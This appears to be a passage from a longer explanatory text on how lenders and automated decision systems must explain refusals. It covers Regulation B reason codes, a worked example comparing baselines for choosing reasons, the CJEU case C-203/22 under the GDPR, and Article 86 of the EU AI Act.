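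Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

The interpretation also accepts more than one method of choosing the reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These are two baselines, and they can give different answers. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 50:

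| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| Credit history | 12 | 25 | 27 |
| Existing debt | 18 | 21 | 25 |

Her main shortfall is credit history (13 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, and income (18 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Neither reason passes the necessity check by itself. Raising her credit history score to 25 would bring her total to 63 points, and raising her income score to 38 would bring it to 68, so the lender would still refuse her in either case.

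A notice of this kind is a negative explanation because it answers why the lender did not approve the loan. It is a limited one, since the applicant doesn't learn how large a change she needs, whether one change is enough, or whom the lender compared her with.

In the European Union, lawyers argued for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation. The phrase about obtaining an explanation of a decision appears in a recital, which isn't binding, but Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that means (case C-203/22). After an automated credit check, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of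 the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement.

The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and closer to a full negative explanation than anything Regulation B requires. Like a counterfactual explanation, though, it can be true and still leave out other changes that would also have led to approval.

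The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is taking effect in stages, gives people a further right in Article 86. A person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. Article 86 does not mention alternatives or changes that would have led to another outcome, so an organization could plausibly comply by describing how it reached a refusal, without saying what would have led to approval.
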